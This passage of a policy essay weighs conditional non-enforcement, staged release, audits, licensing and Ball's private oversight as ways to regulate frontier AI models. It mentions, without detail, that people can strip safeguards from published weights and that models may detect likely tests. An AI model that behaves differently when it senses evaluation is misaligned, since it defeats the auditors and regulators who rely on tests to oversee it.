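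Some users also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, it restored access for paying customers within days because so many complained. No regulator was involved, and the replacement was supposed to be better.

However, a model that runs on its developer's computers is technically much easier to withdraw than an antibody test or an e-cigarette. The developer can move every user to an older version within hours, and there is no stock in shops or people's homes. Instead of a full withdrawal, the regulator could also ask the developer to stop new sign-ups, switch off one ability, such as running code without supervision, or limit the model to customers whose identity it has checked. Threats to impose these measures are more credible than the threat of a shutdown because the measures disrupt users less.

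Conditional non-enforcement works only if an acceptable older version of the product is still available. A regulator could require the developer to keep one running and to show, before each expansion, that customers can switch to it. That would be expensive, but it would prevent the developer from becoming too large to regulate.

None of this applies once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can copy them and no order to the developer will recall the copies. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) notes that developers of open models often cannot monitor how people use them, and that malicious users can remove the safeguards, frequently with little computing power. He thought the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risks, but that this could change.

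A regulator could exclude the publication of model weights from any temporary leniency and require full approval for it. It would then never promise to reverse a release that cannot be undone. Researchers and small companies would wait longer for models they could study and adapt. The rule would also not address stolen weights or weights that developers in other countries publish.

### What the bargain adds

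Even if a regulator can make conditional non-enforcement work, there may be simpler ways to get everything it would gain. The EU's AI Office can already demand documents from OpenAI and Anthropic and fine them if they do not answer. Both companies have also given evaluators access without any promise of leniency. Anthropic notes that it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

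The weakness of voluntary access is that the company decides how much to give. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's pilot and considers its partners credible. He thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the accord, but not Altman's earlier promise of employee-level access. A binding condition could set a minimum level of access that a company could not quietly lower in a difficult year.

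But a law could set the same minimum without suspending anything. The bargain adds earlier experience of ordinary use. Bean and colleagues found that people using chatbots did much worse than the chatbots did alone, and a review that tested only the model would have missed this. A limited release would let the regulator see such problems while few people were exposed to them.

Whether this makes people safer depends on the alternative. Early release under supervision is less safe than a strict review that keeps dangerous models off the market, but it provides information and brings benefits sooner. It could improve both safety and information compared with the present American system, in which developers release models without anyone's approval. Supporters and critics of the bargain can therefore both be right if they are comparing it with different alternatives.

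The bargain must also attract the developers whose models most need monitoring. As with TEMPO, a company with a doubtful product could easily avoid a frontier policy unless the regulator enforced the review requirement against developers that refused its conditions.

### How a frontier policy might work

Suppose a legislature requires approval before a developer releases a frontier model, and lets the regulator suspend the requirement for developers that accept conditions. The terms might look like this:

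- **Entry evidence:** Embedded evaluators examine the model during training and internal use, then give the regulator an unredacted report. The developer submits its test results and explains why the remaining risks are acceptable.
- **Staged release:** The model goes to 10,000 users, then to a million, then to everyone. The regulator must agree in writing to each expansion.
- **Incident reports:** The developer reports serious harms and near misses within 72 hours. It also reports total use, so that the regulator can calculate rates.
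- **Automatic expiry:** Permission for each stage ends after 26 weeks unless the regulator renews it. If it does not, users return to the previous version.
- **Weights:** The developer may not publish them without full approval.

This is stricter than TEMPO, which has no common deadline and does not limit each manufacturer to a fixed number of patients at each stage. It would still fail in several ways.

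The first 10,000 users are unlikely to include the most dangerous ones. If one person in 10 million would try to use the model to build a weapon, the expected number of such people is 0.001 in the first stage and 50 in a release to 500 million people. A staged release tests how ordinary people use the model, so the entry evidence has to provide almost all the information about deliberate misuse.

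Another problem is that developers change their models' weights almost every week, as Ball observes. If each update restarted the 26 weeks, no model would leave the first stage. If no update did, the regulator could be relying on evidence about a model that nobody uses any more. The regulator could restart the period only for large updates, but a small change in training can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. Developers might also leave the scheme rather than wait for reviews of their updates, as Upstart did.

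The timetable may also be too slow for the industry. White's letter cites METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Two 26-week stages before full release would take a year, and the developer might replace the model several times in that period. Shorter stages would fit the market better but produce fewer user-weeks. The regulator could recover some of them by admitting more users to the second stage, although that would expose more people to any harm.

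Finally, automatic expiry works only if the regulator is ready to decide when permission expires. An agency with a backlog would have to choose between withdrawing a popular model that has caused no problems and renewing permission without a proper review. It would probably renew, and after a few renewals the deadline would have little effect. A legislature could limit the number of renewals and charge developers enough to pay for the reviewers.

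### Audits, licences and private oversight

People who favour mandatory audits before release argue that a company acting alone cannot hold back a model it considers dangerous without losing customers to rivals, so someone outside the company must have the power to stop the release. Disclosure laws do not give anyone that power, so a company could publish everything California requires and still release a model that worried its own safety staff. Supporters of audits think doubtful evidence should delay a release, whereas conditional non-enforcement would by default allow a small one.

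That argument is strongest for catastrophic risks, where incident reports come too late. But auditors face the same problem of models that detect likely tests, and they cannot observe how millions of people will use the models. Supporters reply that a binding standard would give companies a reason to pay for better tests. Illinois will require annual audits, but it will not require developers to pass one before each release.

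Licensing would apply to the developer as a whole. Its supporters compare frontier AI to banking or nuclear power, where regulators license an operator and keep inspecting it. A licence could cover security, internal use and how the company handles staff warnings, and the regulator could suspend the licence before a dangerous model reached the public. Licensing would also work better with weekly updates, because the regulator would not have to treat each one as a new product.

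Ball agrees that companies are a better target for regulation than individual models, partly because any technical threshold for "frontier" soon goes out of date. But he opposes a single government regulator. He expects lawyers, doctors and other professions to lobby it to restrict AI products that compete with them. He also thinks governments adopt new technology too slowly to supervise AI well, and that Congress may not fund the work, since it has underfunded the office that enforces export controls on chips. A lack of funding would be at least as serious a problem for conditional non-enforcement, which needs a regulator that can review evidence every few months.

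His alternative is private oversight that developers can choose to join. The government would authorise and supervise several private bodies. A developer that opted in would have to satisfy one of them that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, it would get protection from tort claims over customers' misuse of its models. If a criminal used a model to defraud a pensioner, for example, the pensioner could still sue the criminal but not the developer. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

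Ball argues that competition would push the private bodies to find cheaper and better methods of checking. He also expects developers to share sensitive information more readily with a neutral body than with a regulator that might use it against them. Such reluctance to share with a regulator would be a problem for conditional non-enforcement, unless the regulator promises not to base a case on a company's own reports.

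The main danger of Ball's plan is that developers would choose the least demanding private body. He includes safeguards against this, but they depend on the government supervising those bodies well, which requires some of the expertise he doubts it can maintain. Victims of misuse would also lose a possible source of compensation under his plan. Under conditional non-enforcement, the government refrains from using its own enforcement power, but injured people can still sue.

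| | Conditional non-enforcement | Mandatory audits | Licensing | Ball's private oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | A regulator | An independent auditor, backed by a regulator | A regulator | A private body that the government has authorised |
| **What the developer gains** | Earlier release | Permission to release a model | Permission to operate | Protection from some lawsuits |
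| **If the evidence is unclear** | A limited release | No release | Depends on the licence | Depends on the private body's standard |
| **If the developer refuses** | It needs full approval | It may not release the model | It may not operate | It keeps its ordinary liability |

A legislature could also combine these approaches. For example, if it required audits before release but there were too few qualified auditors, it could let the regulator suspend the requirement for two years on conditions like those above. The private bodies in Ball's plan could supply some of the auditors. The law itself should set an end date for the suspension, which could otherwise last as long as the FDA's draft software policy of the 1980s did.
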